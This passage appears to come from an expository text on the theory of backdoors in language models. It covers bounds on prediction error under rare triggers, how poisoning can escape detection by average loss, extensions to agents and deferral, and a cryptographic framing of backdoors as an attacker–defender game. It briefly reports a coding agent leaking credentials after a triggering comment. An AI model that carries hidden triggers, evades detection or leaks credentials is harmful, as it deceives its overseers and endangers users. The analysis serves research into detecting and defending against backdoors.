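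Suppose that a network's average log loss is $\eta$ bits per sequence above the best possible. Li and Teng prove that its total squared prediction error in an environment of weight $w$ is at most about

$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

For a perfect mixture the error is at most $\ln(1/w)$, as before, or 13.8 for an environment with a weight of one in a million. If the network falls short of a perfect mixture by only a thousandth of a bit, the extra term is 1,000 and the bound rises to about 1,100. In general, this bound can't be improved, except perhaps in its constant.

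The proof that the extra term is unavoidable in effect builds a backdoor. It starts with a perfect mixture and an opening string that occurs with probability $q$, then replaces the $N$ predictions after that string with coin flips and leaves all other predictions unchanged. This raises the average loss by at most $qN$ bits. In an environment that always begins with the string and continues in a fixed way, each of those $N$ predictions adds one half to the squared error. If $q$ is one in a million and $N$ is 1,000, the average loss rises by at most a thousandth of a bit, while the squared error in that environment rises by 500.

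The excess error, averaged over all the environments in proportion to their weights, is only of order $\eta$. This is why a network can do very well on benchmarks and still behave in almost any way after a rare string.

The same arithmetic applies to the poisoning experiments, where a hundred poisoned documents produced no backdoor in the model with 13 billion parameters. Even if that model's loss on each document was the full 2,600 bits higher than a backdoor rule's, the difference averages a millionth of a bit per token over 260 billion tokens of training text. A network could miss such a pattern entirely, and a developer watching the average loss would not see it.

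Li and Teng also show that the bound improves if developers give a rare environment more weight, which they offer as a reason for fine-tuning and synthetic data. Raising an environment's weight from one in a million to one in a hundred, at the same excess loss, reduces the extra term from 1,000 to 0.1. For a backdoor, this means training on triggered prompts, which requires knowing the trigger.

Suwandi extends the analysis to agents, which choose actions and then predict what will follow. This adds a second source of error, because an action that was rare in training may become common when the agent plans for itself, particularly if the network's predictions about it are too optimistic. If $\kappa$ is the largest factor by which a situation becomes more common, the extra term can grow to the order of $\kappa\eta/w$. With $\kappa$ at 100, the term of 1,000 can grow to about 100,000. The effects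 of rare actions and rare tasks don't always multiply, because a rare task raises the error only once the agent has observed something that reveals which task it faces.

The comment that triggered the coding agent's credential leak and the command that leaked the credentials were both rare in ordinary work, and average loss is least informative about behaviour in such cases.

Suwandi's results also apply to agents that defer to a human mentor, as Cohen's imitator does. Using an approximate predictor can change when the agent defers. If the prediction error is small enough, a cautious threshold can ensure that the agent asks for help whenever the ideal agent would have. Even so, Suwandi gives an example in which two agents defer at the same moments and one of them still fails to avoid a bad event in a particular task. The results also assume a small excess loss on the right distribution, which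 low loss on the training examples can't establish.

### Backdoors as a game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) avoid priors and weights by treating a backdoor as a move in a game between an attacker and a defender. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) explains that the attacker chooses the backdoored function. The defender receives a function and one input, and must decide whether they are an ordinary function and input or a backdoored function and its trigger. A defender with unlimited computing power can win if the two functions are close enough. A defender who must finish in polynomial time, the usual standard for a practical algorithm, can lose because the attacker can hide the backdoor with a cryptographic secret key. The defender could still win with the key, so Hilton suggests studying the training data and watching the network while the backdoor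 forms. The game's theorems don't depend on how a network learns, so they hold despite the differences between gradient descent and Bayes's rule, but for the same reason they don't predict how long a backdoor will last under further training.
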